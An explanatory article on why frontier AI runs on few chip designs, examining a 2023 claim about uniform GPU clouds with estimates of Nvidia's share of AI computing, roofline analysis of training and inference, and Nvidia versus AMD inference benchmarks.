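# Why frontier AI runs on so few kinds of chip, and the case for and against uniform GPU clouds

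## What is being claimed about AI chips and GPU clouds?

Companies that develop large AI models train and run them on accelerators, chips that do the models' matrix arithmetic much faster than ordinary processors can. Only a few designs matter commercially. Nvidia's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) have the most users. Google designs the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Amazon designs Trainium, and AMD sells GPUs that compete with Nvidia's. Many developers own none of these chips and rent them from cloud companies, whose machines look much the same.

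*GPU Cloud Economics Explained* (2023), by Dylan Patel and Daniel Nishball of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, argued that GPU clouds were so alike because customers all wanted to do similar things and signed long contracts, and because one Nvidia chip, the H100, did nearly everything best. The article describes the market as of December 2023, and the market has changed a good deal since.

### What an accelerator does

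A large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of weights, which are billions of numbers arranged in large matrices. To produce text, a computer multiplies those matrices by numbers that represent the prompt. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes a TPU as a core for matrix multiplication plus a stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is fast memory beside the processor. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) describes a modern GPU in nearly the same way, but with many small cores instead of a TPU's one or two big ones.

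Matrix multiplication suits this design because it reuses data. Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers in the schoolbook way takes a billion multiplications but only two million input numbers, so each number is used in a thousand multiplications. Fetching a number from memory outside the chip takes far more energy than calculating with it. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, put the energy needed to read 64 bits from such memory at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, against a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip. These are order-of-magnitude figures, but the gap is wide enough to show why accelerator designers care so much about memory.

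Training sets the model's weights by running data through the model, measuring how far the output is from the target, adjusting the weights slightly, and repeating this many times. The largest models need many accelerators at once, which *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025) describes as working synchronously over very fast networks. In synchronous training, every chip must finish a step before any can begin the next.

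Inference means running the finished model to answer requests, and it has two phases. The accelerator first processes the whole prompt in parallel, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. It then generates the answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and for each token it has to read the weights from memory again. How To Scale Your Model gives the example of a model with 200 billion weights, which fill 400 gigabytes at two bytes each. Split across 32 fourth-generation TPUs, that comes to 12.5 gigabytes per chip. Each chip needs about 10 milliseconds to read its share, so each new token takes at least that long.

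Operators get around part of this by batching, which means processing many requests together so that one reading of the weights serves all of them. High-volume inference is batched this way. Because it does more arithmetic for each byte of weights it reads, it resembles training more closely than a single user's chat does. Many accelerators in the Lincoln survey can do both training and inference. Patel and Nishball took a position on the harder question of whether the same chip is best at both.

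### What cloud companies sell, and which companies sell it

*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), the US government's standard account, defines a cloud as on-demand access, over a network, to a shared pool of computing resources. Customers can order capacity without talking to a salesperson and add or return it quickly, and the provider meters what they use. Some clouds sell finished software or a platform for building it. Others sell infrastructure, meaning processing, storage and networks on which customers run whatever they like. GPU clouds mostly sell infrastructure, and they often give customers a bare server with no layer of the provider's software in between.

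The hyperscalers are the largest owners of clouds and data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead the cloud business, with 26, 19 and 16 percent of a $168 billion market in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Oracle had 4 percent. Meta is a hyperscaler by the size of its data centres, but *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) groups it with xAI among the companies that owned large numbers of GPUs and did not rent them out. Companies can move between these categories. Two years later, Synergy ranked SpaceX, which bought xAI in 2026, sixth among the sellers.

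Neoclouds are cloud companies whose main business is renting out accelerators. CoreWeave is the largest, and others include Crusoe, Lambda and Nebius. *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (Synergy Research Group, 2026) estimates that their combined revenue passed $25 billion in 2025. This was small compared with the hyperscalers' revenue but was growing far faster. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (SemiAnalysis, 2025) counted 209 companies renting out GPUs in November 2025, including hyperscalers, up from 124 thirteen months earlier. Hyperscalers sometimes rent from neoclouds too. In 2024 Microsoft was spending about $200 million a month on GPU capacity from neoclouds, according to Patel and Nishball's figures, despite having its own teams to build and run data centres.

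### The argument of December 2023

Patel and Nishball wanted to explain why so many companies had suddenly entered this business. They had received more than a dozen proposals for funding new GPU clouds. Their explanation was mainly financial. Buying the hardware made up roughly four-fifths of the monthly cost of a GPU server, so anyone who could raise the capital could compete, even with a mediocre data centre. But this explanation also assumes that customers don't want dozens of different machines and a large catalogue of software services, since capital alone would then do little to help a newcomer compete. Patel and Nishball covered this assumption in a few sentences, but it has three parts that are worth considering separately.

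The workload claim is that AI jobs resemble one another. A general-purpose cloud has to offer many options for processors, storage, memory and networking, whereas a GPU cloud "needs far fewer options due to the relative homogeneity of workloads". Customers mostly decide how many GPUs they need, provided the network between them is fast enough. To support the related claim that a cloud's own software adds little, Patel and Nishball pointed out that Amazon used Nvidia's NeMo software for its own Titan model, even though it sells SageMaker, a platform for building models. They conceded that the two products are not quite comparable, and this single example concerns software more than hardware.

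The commitment claim is that customers generally reserve servers "for long time scales", but Patel and Nishball don't say how many months or years. A cloud that rents by the hour must stock machines that will suit whoever comes next, while one with a three-year customer can buy what that customer ordered. Customers with multi-year reservations make little use of the freedom to scale down, which Mell and Grance treated as an essential part of cloud computing. Long commitments do not by themselves produce uniform hardware, though, because an unusual machine might be worth the trouble for a customer who will stay for years.

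The current market has both long and short contracts. A SemiAnalysis price list covers terms from on-demand rental to five years. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026) reports that CoreWeave's order backlog was about $132.5 billion in late 2026. That is around ten times the revenue the company expected for the year, but the contracts don't necessarily last ten years, because much of the backlog may be for capacity that CoreWeave has yet to switch on.

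The boldest claim is Patel and Nishball's, that "the H100 is the optimal GPU for basically all modern use cases". They named LLM training and high-volume inference for both LLMs and diffusion models, which many image generators use. The claim covers only GPUs, so Google's TPUs could have been better for some of these jobs without making it false. It is also unclear from the sentence whether "optimal" refers to speed, cost, or cost per unit of work. Sellers at the time were more specific. According to Latent Space's *$2 H100s*, they told investors and founders that the H100 was three times as powerful as its predecessor, the A100, for twice the price. If that was right, a dollar spent on H100s bought 50% more computing than a dollar spent on A100s.

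The H100's popularity would be poor evidence for the claim about it, because people buy what they can get in a shortage. *Nvidia H100 GPUs*, a widely read essay from August 2023, described AI as possibly bottlenecked by the supply of GPUs. Comparing what each chip costs to run on the same job is better evidence. Two weeks after making the claim, Patel and Nishball did this in *Inference Race To The Bottom* (2023), which priced inference for Mixtral, an open model, on the H100, the A100, Nvidia's newer H200 and AMD's MI300X. The two analysts also did not expect H100 owners to stay comfortable. In *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (2025), Patel, Chen and Nishball wrote that the rental market's exuberance had cooled, as the December 2023 report had predicted.

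None of these claims implies the others. Workloads could be similar while three different chips handled them equally well, which would give clouds no technical reason to converge on one. Or workloads could vary widely, and one flexible chip might still be the best for nearly all of them. A fall in the H100's standing is therefore not evidence for or against the claim about workloads.

### Four things that "uniform" can mean

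The word "uniform" covers several arrangements here, and people who agree that AI hardware is uniform may have different ones in mind.

One kind of uniformity is using the same model of chip throughout a single training run. Engineers have a direct reason to want this in synchronous training, because a slower chip would hold up all the others.

A company can satisfy that condition in every run and still own five kinds of accelerator in five buildings. Uniformity across a fleet means using one accelerator model, or at least one vendor's line, in all of a cloud's data centres. This is the sense that matters to the cloud's own staff, who have to stock spare parts and learn how the machines fail.

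Customers care more about whether different clouds sell the same product, because if they do, customers can take their work elsewhere. In 2024 the neoclouds nearly did. Patel and Nishball's guide for would-be founders describes a standard setup of servers with eight H100s and eight network links of 400 gigabits per second, in clusters that most often had 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 GPUs. Google Cloud also rented out H100s, but with links half as fast, so its product was different even though the chip was the same. The guide gives the slower links as one of the main reasons many firms avoided Google Cloud.

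Finally, chips with different designs can depend on the same factories and parts. Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs both need high-bandwidth memory, which has been in short supply since 2025. Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency forecast that the shortage will last at least until the end of 2027. A buyer who splits an order between the two designs is still exposed to that shortage.

Google's chips are uniform within a pod but mixed across its fleet. A full TPU v5p pod contains 8,960 identical chips, so a training run inside it uses only one kind of chip. Google also rents out Nvidia H100s, so its fleet as a whole is mixed.

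### One chip, or one line of chips

The H100 is a single chip model. Nvidia groups its models into generations named after scientists. Baseten's *GPU Architecture Generations* places the A100 in Ampere, the H100 and H200 in Hopper, and the B200 and B300 in Blackwell. Rubin is the newest generation. In their first quarter of sales, systems built on it brought in $20 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in revenue (Shilov, November 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). These generations form a GPU line, which is a series of successive products from one vendor that run the same software. Nvidia's line runs CUDA, the company's programming platform, which works only on Nvidia GPUs.

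If the 2023 claim was about the H100 alone, it soon went out of date, because vendors release a new generation of chips roughly every year. By November 2025, SemiAnalysis was reporting that the H200 and B200 had arrived in large numbers, along with AMD's MI325X and MI355X. The firm's rental price list covers nine accelerators, including the H100.

Six of the nine are Nvidia's, however, so the claim can be true of Nvidia's product line even if it is false of any single chip. A customer who moves from the H100 to the B200 changes chips but keeps the same vendor and programming platform, and a cloud that replaces its H100s with B200s and later with Rubin stays within the same line.

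The claim about Nvidia's product line is also easier to defend, because it allows for differences between machines. An H100 server holds eight GPUs, while Nvidia's newer NVL72 systems join 72 in one rack over very fast links, and software written for eight may need rework to make full use of 72. A cloud that owns both kinds has two products to maintain and price, even though both are Nvidia's. Evidence against the claim has to come from work that moves from Nvidia to AMD's GPUs, TPUs or Trainium.

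## How much of the world's AI computing runs on Nvidia chips?

Nvidia's chips provide 65 percent of all the AI computing capacity that chip designers had delivered by the end of 2025, according to the most complete public estimate. Google's provide 18 percent, and chips from Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei provide most of the rest. These figures come from *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI.

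Chip designers rarely publish unit sales, so Epoch AI estimates them from revenue. For Nvidia, it takes the AI computing revenue that the company reports each quarter, splits it between chip models with the help of remarks on earnings calls, and divides by an estimated price for each model. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since disclosed that the company shipped 4 million Hopper-generation GPUs and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation outside China up to October 2025. Epoch AI's estimates were 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Blackwell estimate was 15 percent too low, which is a tolerable error when estimating Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing.

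The estimates for other designers' chips are less reliable. In January 2026 Epoch AI raised its figure for TPU capacity by 36 percent after expert feedback. In March it cut its count of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million because Amazon disclosed a number.

### What an H100-equivalent measures

Adding TPUs to Trainium chips and GPUs requires a common unit, and Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent. It takes the peak number of 8-bit operations that a chip can perform each second, according to its specification, and divides by the same figure for the H100. (An 8-bit operation works on low-precision numbers, which take less memory. AI companies now widely use them for inference, and the major labs also train with them.)

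The H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion operations per second and the Trainium2 at 1,299 trillion, about 0.66 times as many, so a million Trainium2 chips count as roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents. Google's TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100s, Nvidia's B200 as 2.5, and the old A100 as just under a third of one.

The H100-equivalent measures only arithmetic performance. An H200 counts as one, the same as an H100, even though it has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, which matters when fitting a large model onto few chips. The unit also doesn't account for software quality or the speed of the links between chips, so Google Cloud's H100s count the same as everyone else's despite their slower links. Epoch AI warns that an H100-equivalent supplied by AMD's MI300X may be more or less useful than one supplied by a TPU or a B300, depending on the job. The conversion is most accurate for training,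 where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck.

For inference, the error can be large. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combined chip sales with an index of inference performance. The world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6 times in a year, while capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6 times. A chip designer's share of H100-equivalents therefore does not exactly match its share of useful work, and the difference could favour any of the designers.

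Two other estimates are consistent with the 65 percent figure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Nvidia's sales at more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, or about 65 percent of that total. This check is only partly independent, because Epoch AI produced all the numbers.

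### How far Nvidia's share has fallen

In Epoch AI's cumulative figures, Nvidia's share falls from 100 percent in 2022 to 65 percent in 2025. Most of that drop is an artefact of when tracking began for each chip. The data cover Nvidia from 2022, TPUs from 2023, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from 2024. Google was already using TPUs in 2022, but that year's total omits them.

Comparing Nvidia with Google alone, starting in 2023, avoids the problem. According to yearly totals of the quarterly estimates Epoch AI published in January 2026, Nvidia supplied 85 percent of the two companies' combined new capacity in 2023, 82 percent in 2024, and 76 percent in the first nine months of 2025. So Nvidia lost about nine percentage points to Google, rather than thirty-five.

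Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, which uses the same unit, covers the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents, or 65.5 percent of the total. Google shipped 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000. Nvidia's share of the combined Nvidia and Google shipments was 75 percent, almost unchanged from earlier in the year.

Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips, doubled its TPU shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents or about 800,000 chips, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. That is also about double Google's total for the last quarter of 2025, and the whole market has been growing at a similar pace. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown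 about 2.5 times a year since 2024, or doubled every three quarters. If that trend held through 2026, Google's share of new capacity was still a little over a fifth, though it was higher if Nvidia grew more slowly than the trend.

### Shares by other measures

Nvidia's share depends heavily on what goes into the total.

| Measure | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|
| Capacity delivered up to the end of 2025 | 65% |
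| New capacity, last quarter of 2025 | 65.5% |
| Estimated spending on chips, third quarter of 2025 | about 77% |
| New capacity without Google's and Amazon's own chips, last quarter of 2025 | about 89% |
| Mentions of chips in AI research papers, 2026 | about 91% |

The spending figure comes from multiplying the units in Epoch AI's January table by its average prices. Nvidia's share of capacity in the same table and quarter was only 61 percent. The later cut to the Trainium2 estimate would raise both figures by two or three points. Nvidia's share of spending is higher because its customers pay far more for the same amount of computing. At Epoch AI's prices, a B200 costs almost $15,000 per H100-equivalent and Google's TPU v6e less than $5,000. The TPU price is what Google pays its supplier, Broadcom, so it includes Broadcom's profit but not Google's.

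Excluding Google's and Amazon's chips raises Nvidia's share from 65 percent to 89 percent. The remaining chips come from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, the three designers in Voronoi's count that sell to other companies. The higher figure better describes the market for a firm that wanted to buy accelerators in 2025 and install them in its own building. It would be misleading for a firm willing to rent, because Google and Amazon both rent out their own chips.

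Nvidia's share is highest in research papers, but this measure is the least informative about frontier AI, because it mostly reflects which machines academics can get and lags the market by years. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts the chips that AI papers name. Nvidia accounts for 44,715 of 49,339 mentions, or 91 percent, in a full-year projection based on papers published up to June. More than 6,500 of Nvidia's mentions are for the RTX 4090, a gaming card. The most cited chip is the A100, with 15,327 mentions, although Nvidia had almost stopped selling it by the end of 2023. Nvidia's newer Blackwell family has 902 in total. Mentions of TPUs were on course to fall 7 percent in the same year that Broadcom's shipments of them doubled in a single quarter. The largest developers also publish less of their best work than they used to, and researchers who use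 a model through a cloud service often can't say what chip it ran on.

### A concentration index, and why it fits badly

Competition authorities often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among ten companies scores 1,000. Under the US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

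Nvidia's 65 percent of cumulative capacity contributes 4,225 to the index, and Google's 18 percent contributes 324. The remaining 17 percent adds about 96 if Amazon, AMD and Huawei hold equal parts, and close to 289 if one of them holds nearly all of it. The index is therefore between about 4,650 and 4,840, more than two and a half times the guidelines' threshold.

But the index is designed for companies that compete to sell to the same customers, and Google and Amazon designed their chips primarily for their own use. A startup that disliked Nvidia's prices in 2025 could not order TPUs in bulk instead. Without the in-house chips, the index for new capacity in the last quarter of 2025 rises to about 8,000. That figure, however, leaves out the pressure that TPUs and Trainium put on Nvidia. Google needs fewer GPUs because it installs TPUs, and when it rents TPUs to cloud customers, it takes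 business from other companies that buy from Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also hard to account for, because Epoch AI (2026) found no evidence of significant sales outside China and assigns all of them to Chinese buyers. Every version of the index indicates high concentration, but none is a good measure of how freely Nvidia can set its prices.

### Turnover inside Nvidia's line

Nvidia's overall share changed slowly, but the chips it sold changed almost completely. The table shows each chip's share of Nvidia's estimated AI chip sales, again based on Epoch AI's figures for units sold and average prices.

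| Third quarter of | A100 | H100 and H200 | B200 | B300 | Versions for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 94% | 6% | – | – | – |
| 2023 | 7% | 71% | – | – | 22% |
| 2024 | – | 86% | – | – | 14% |
| 2025 | – | 8% | 33% | 59% | under 1% |

Nvidia made the versions for China weaker to comply with US export rules. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January 2026 that the B300 was bringing in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and that the H100's share had fallen below ten percent.

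This settles the ambiguity in Patel and Nishball's claim about the H100, at least for purchases. Buyers switched from the H100 within about two years of the claim, nearly all of them to another Nvidia chip.

The older chips stayed in data centres, however. In the clusters that Air Street Press tracks, owners had about 461,000 Hopper GPUs running in July 2026, compared with about 120,000 Blackwell GPUs. Those clusters are a small and unrepresentative part of the millions of GPUs Nvidia has sold, because private companies disclose little about their fleets. Still, they show why a customer can easily rent an H100 long after the hyperscalers have stopped ordering it.

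### Which developers use which chips

The global share is an average over companies that have made very different choices.

OpenAI had the most conventional fleet at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, it used mostly Nvidia chips and rented them from cloud companies, mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. OpenAI disclosed that its capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 1.9 gigawatts corresponds to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. A second calculation, based on OpenAI's cloud bills and market rental prices, gives 1.64 million.

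Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rented a mix of Trainium2 chips from Amazon, TPUs from Google, and Nvidia GPUs. Its total capacity was about 1.4 gigawatts, according to a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, though OpenAI may have had reason to understate a rival's capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2 made up about half of the power, within a range of 35 to 70 percent. Its share of the computing, measured in H100-equivalents, was somewhat smaller, around 45 percent, because Trainium2 provides less computing per megawatt than the other chips. Much of the Trainium2 capacity was at Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which held about 700,000 of the chips at the end of 2025. Anthropic was probably the only major user there.

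The two companies' cloud spending doesn't quite match their estimated capacity. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42 percent of what OpenAI spent, but had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power at the end of the year. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or may have paid less because TPUs and Trainium are cheaper. The estimate of Anthropic's fleet could also be too high.

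Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trains and runs its models on TPUs. TPUs make up almost 4 million of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents, but DeepMind's share is hard to determine because Google also needs chips for its core business, such as recommending advertisements, and rents others to customers, including Anthropic.

Meta also has to divide one fleet between its frontier models and its advertising business, but most of the computing power it has bought came from Nvidia. It designs its own chip as well, which Epoch AI leaves out because Meta makes far fewer of them than Google makes TPUs. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, relies on very large Nvidia clusters. Colossus 1 has 200,000 Hopper GPUs, more than any other Hopper site in Air Street Press' index, and in July 2026 the company was installing roughly 110,000 newer GPUs at Colossus 2. Some of these fleets now overlap, because in 2026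 Anthropic began renting capacity from SpaceX and CoreWeave too.

By the end of 2025, the largest training efforts already differed in how much they relied on Nvidia. Google's models did not depend on it, Anthropic's depended on it in part, and those of OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI depended on it heavily.

### The deals of October 2026

Contracts for future capacity point to a more mixed supply, especially at OpenAI. By July 2026, Air Street Press had counted 26 gigawatts in OpenAI deals with a published size: 10 of Nvidia systems, 6 of AMD GPUs, and 10 of a custom chip that Broadcom is making for OpenAI. OpenAI ran almost entirely on Nvidia chips, but it had ordered more than 60 percent of its disclosed future capacity from other suppliers. Anthropic had 1 gigawatt of Nvidia systems and 5 of other chips, but the 5 is an undercount because its TPU and Trainium contracts are only partly public.

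*Google's TPU Moment, with OpenAI, Oracle & Anthropic* (Parekh, 2026) reports that, within days of each other in late October, OpenAI said it planned to buy Google's TPUs and Oracle became the first major cloud company outside Google to offer them. Oracle plans to start renting them out in 2027. Until then, Google is the only large cloud company that rents out TPUs, and it competes with many of the AI developers that might want them. Once other companies buy TPUs for their own data centres, it will make less sense to leave them out of a count of chips on the open market, and including them will by itself lower Nvidia's 89 percent share.

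In the same week, Anthropic disclosed how much computing it had committed to pay for in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Parekh puts the part tied to TPUs at roughly $400 billion. One press report gives a total of $567 billion and another about $800 billion, so they cannot be counting the same obligations. TPUs would account for about 70 percent of the smaller total or half of the larger one. Either share would be a large change from the end of 2025, when Trainium2 was the largest part of Anthropic's fleet.

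These sums are large even by Nvidia's standards, but they are promises to pay for computing over several years, and chips are only part of the cost. Forecast TPU sales are a better comparison. One analyst whom Parekh cites expects TPU sales of $138 billion in all of 2028, only about a fifth more than Nvidia's revenue in a single recent quarter.

It is also uncertain how quickly the new chips will come into use. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, told analysts in September that the company could ship "significantly more" than its forecast assumed (Millward 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). He worried that customers might not have data centres ready for the chips.

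## Why can one chip serve both training and high-volume inference?

One design can suit both training and inference if both need a similar balance of arithmetic and memory. A chip fetches numbers from memory while it calculates with the ones it already has, so the slower activity limits its speed. Training needs a lot of arithmetic for every byte it reads, while inference can need very little unless operators batch requests.

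### The roofline rule

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations that a program performs for each byte it reads from memory. The roofline rule uses it to put a ceiling on speed:

achievable speed = the lower of *peak arithmetic speed* and *arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth*

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes that memory can deliver each second. On a graph of speed against intensity, the line for maximum speed slopes upwards and then goes flat, like a roof.

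An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and its memory can deliver 3.35 trillion bytes a second, which works out to about 591 operations per byte. If a program does fewer operations than that for each byte it reads from memory, the arithmetic units are idle part of the time.

Suppose the H100 is running a model with 70 billion weights, each stored in 8 bits (one byte). To generate a token, it multiplies every weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, two operations per weight. Reading all 70 gigabytes of weights takes 21 milliseconds, so a single user gets at most 48 tokens a second. The arithmetic for each token takes only 0.07 milliseconds, about 0.3 percent of that time.

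Batching raises the arithmetic intensity in proportion to the number of requests. Counting only the weights, the roofline rule gives these ceilings:

| Requests in the batch | Operations per byte | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total | Arithmetic used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 48 | 48 | 0.3% |
| 32 | 64 | 48 | 1,530 | 11% |
| 295 | 590 | 48 | 14,100 | 100% |
| 590 | 1,180 | 24 | 14,100 | 100% |

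An H100 can process up to about 295 requests at once with almost no slowdown as users are added. Beyond that, its arithmetic units are fully busy, and every new user slows down the others. Storing the weights at 16 bits would not change this threshold, because the chip would take twice as long both to read the weights and to do the arithmetic.

Training is far above the balance point. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) describes a test in which 128 H100s trained a model the size of GPT-3 on 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens for each weight update. The chips can process all of a sequence's tokens in parallel, so even one sequence provides about seven times as many tokens as the balance point requires.

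This is why the words "high volume" matter in Patel and Nishball's 2023 claim about the H100. The H100 has about three times the arithmetic speed of the older A100, but only about 1.6 times the memory bandwidth. A customer serving one request at a time would have gained roughly 1.6 times the speed for what sellers said was twice the price, and would have done better to keep the A100. The H100 was worth its price for customers with enough work to use its extra arithmetic speed.

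### Why the batch doesn't fit on one chip

The table leaves out the KV cache, which takes up a lot of memory. The cache stores intermediate results for every token in the prompt and the answer so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. Every request has its own cache.

The size of the key-value cache depends on the model. Meta's Llama 3 70B stores 163,840 numbers per token, or 164 kilobytes at one byte each, so a request with 8,000 tokens of context takes up 1.3 gigabytes. The weights fill 70 of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory, which leaves room for seven such requests. A batch of 295 would need 387 gigabytes for context and 457 gigabytes with the weights included, which is more than five H100s can hold.

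Stored context also makes inference less like training, because the chip can't reuse one user's context for another. If the batch of 295 is spread across a server with eight H100s, which together read 26.8 terabytes a second, reading the weights and all the context takes 17 milliseconds per token, while the arithmetic takes about 3. The arithmetic units are therefore busy less than a fifth of the time, even though this batch size would balance reading and arithmetic if the chips had to read only the weights. With 1,000 tokens of context per request, they are busy about 60 percent of the time. So batching makes inference most like training when conversations are short, and less so for AI agents, which tend to have long contexts.

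When a model is split so that each chip holds a slice of every matrix, the chips have to combine their partial results at every layer, and Llama 3 70B has 80 layers. Over an ordinary data-centre network, the chips would spend much of their time waiting for data. Vendors therefore build scale-up domains, groups of accelerators with links so fast that software can treat the group almost as one large chip. An H100 can send 450 gigabytes a second to the other GPUs in its server, nine times as much as it can send over a 400-gigabit network link. Its scale-up domain has eight GPUs, while an NVL72 rack's has 72.

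Many of the newest large models benefit from the bigger domain because they use a mixture-of-experts design. DeepSeek R1, an open model from China, has 671 billion weights, most of which belong to experts. Each of its expert layers has 256 experts and sends each token to eight of them. An average expert therefore receives only one token in 32, so a batch has to be 32 times as large, or more than 9,000 requests on an H100, before the expert's weights reach the balance point. No single server has enough memory for that many long conversations.

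Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *InferenceX v2*, ran DeepSeek R1 on the B200 and the GB200 NVL72. The two systems use nearly the same GPU, but the B200 comes in servers of eight and the GB200 in racks of 72, so comparing them isolates the effect of connecting more GPUs fairly well. At 60 tokens a second per user, a GPU in the rack produced just under three times as many tokens as one in the server. At 130 tokens a second, the advantage had nearly vanished and the rack cost more per token. Responding that quickly requires small batches, which fit on eight GPUs.

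More memory per chip helps too. SemiAnalysis compared the GB200 rack with its successor, the GB300, on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights. The GB300 has 288 gigabytes of memory per GPU instead of 192, and reached up to 2.83 times the throughput. SemiAnalysis attributed the gain to the extra memory, although the GB300 also does 4-bit arithmetic faster.

### What a newer chip has to achieve

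The roofline rule gives an upper limit on speed, and real programs fall short of it. In the test with the GPT-3-sized model, the H100s achieved 34 percent of their peak 16-bit speed in January 2024 and 54 percent in December. The hardware was the same, but Nvidia's engineers had rewritten the software in between. How engineers divide the model also matters. Cutting each layer into eight slices, one for each GPU in a server, made the matrices so narrow that their arithmetic intensity fell, and four slices worked better.

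A faster chip is a better buy only if the gain in speed is proportionally larger than the increase in cost. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball estimated that a hyperscaler would pay about $250,000 for an H100 server, including its share of networking and storage, and about $3.9 million for a GB200 NVL72 rack. That is about $31,000 per GPU for the H100 and $54,000 for the GB200. The GB200 also draws 1,200 watts, compared with 700 for the H100. After adding power and other running costs, they put the total cost of ownership, meaning everything a server costs over its life, at about 1.6 times as much for the GB200, so it had to be at least 1.6 times as fast to justify the expense.

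The H100 still had a strong position in training then. Nobody had completed a large training run on the GB200 rack, whose internal copper links kept failing even after long testing. Developers were doing their frontier training on H100s, H200s and Google's TPUs. The 2023 claim covered only GPUs, and it had held up for training for about twenty months, if the H200 counts as an H100 with more memory.

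It failed sooner and more completely for inference on large mixture-of-experts models. In February 2026, Patel and colleagues reported that the GB200 rack delivered up to 55 times as many tokens per GPU as the H100 when each user received 75 tokens a second. A GB300 working at 4 bits reached up to 100 times the H100's rate at 8 bits. These multiples come from favourable operating points and are probably largest at speeds the H100 can barely reach. A typical commercial provider of DeepSeek R1 served each user only about 35 tokens a second. But the GB200 needed only 1.6 times the H100's rate, so even a small fraction of the reported gain would have been enough.

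A 70-billion-weight model fits comfortably on eight H100s and gains much less from a rack of 72 GPUs than a larger model does. H100s can still be a sensible choice for it if the rent is low enough.

### Nvidia against AMD

AMD's GPUs also handle both training and inference, but their inference results depend heavily on which techniques the operator combines. Patel and colleagues compared AMD's MI355X with the B200 using three techniques that large AI services use: 4-bit arithmetic, separate groups of chips for prompts and answers, and spreading a model's experts over many GPUs. The MI355X was competitive when only some of these were used, but fell well behind with all three. The testers blamed AMD's software, which was improving quickly, and some of AMD's 4-bit results had nearly doubled in less than two months.

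Nvidia and AMD drew different conclusions from the same benchmarks. At its 2026 developer conference, Nvidia used them to show the GB300 producing 50 times as many tokens per watt as the Hopper generation, with competitors in between. In *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance*, AMD replies that the MI355X often matches or beats the GB300 when both run in the same mode. That is a fair way to compare the chips, but a buyer will run each one in whatever mode suits it best. In February, the best mode for AMD's chip did not include the combination that the largest services relied on.

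By the summer the gap between the two systems had narrowed. SemiAnalysis ran GLM-5.3, another open Chinese model, on both at three response speeds and priced the results using July 2026 figures.

| Response speed | Tokens per second per chip, GB300 | Tokens per second per chip, MI355X | Cost per million tokens, GB300 | Cost per million tokens, MI355X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest | 17,187 | 9,599 | $0.037 | $0.043 |
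| Middle | 9,535 | 5,720 | $0.067 | $0.073 |
| Fastest | 5,558 | 4,325 | $0.115 | $0.096 |

These costs imply that an hour on the GB300 cost about 1.5 times as much as an hour on AMD's MI355X. At the two slower response speeds, the GB300 produced more than 1.5 times as many tokens, so it was slightly cheaper per token. At the fastest speed it produced only 1.3 times as many, so the MI355X was cheaper. The GB200 rack's lead over the B200 had also shrunk as responses got faster.

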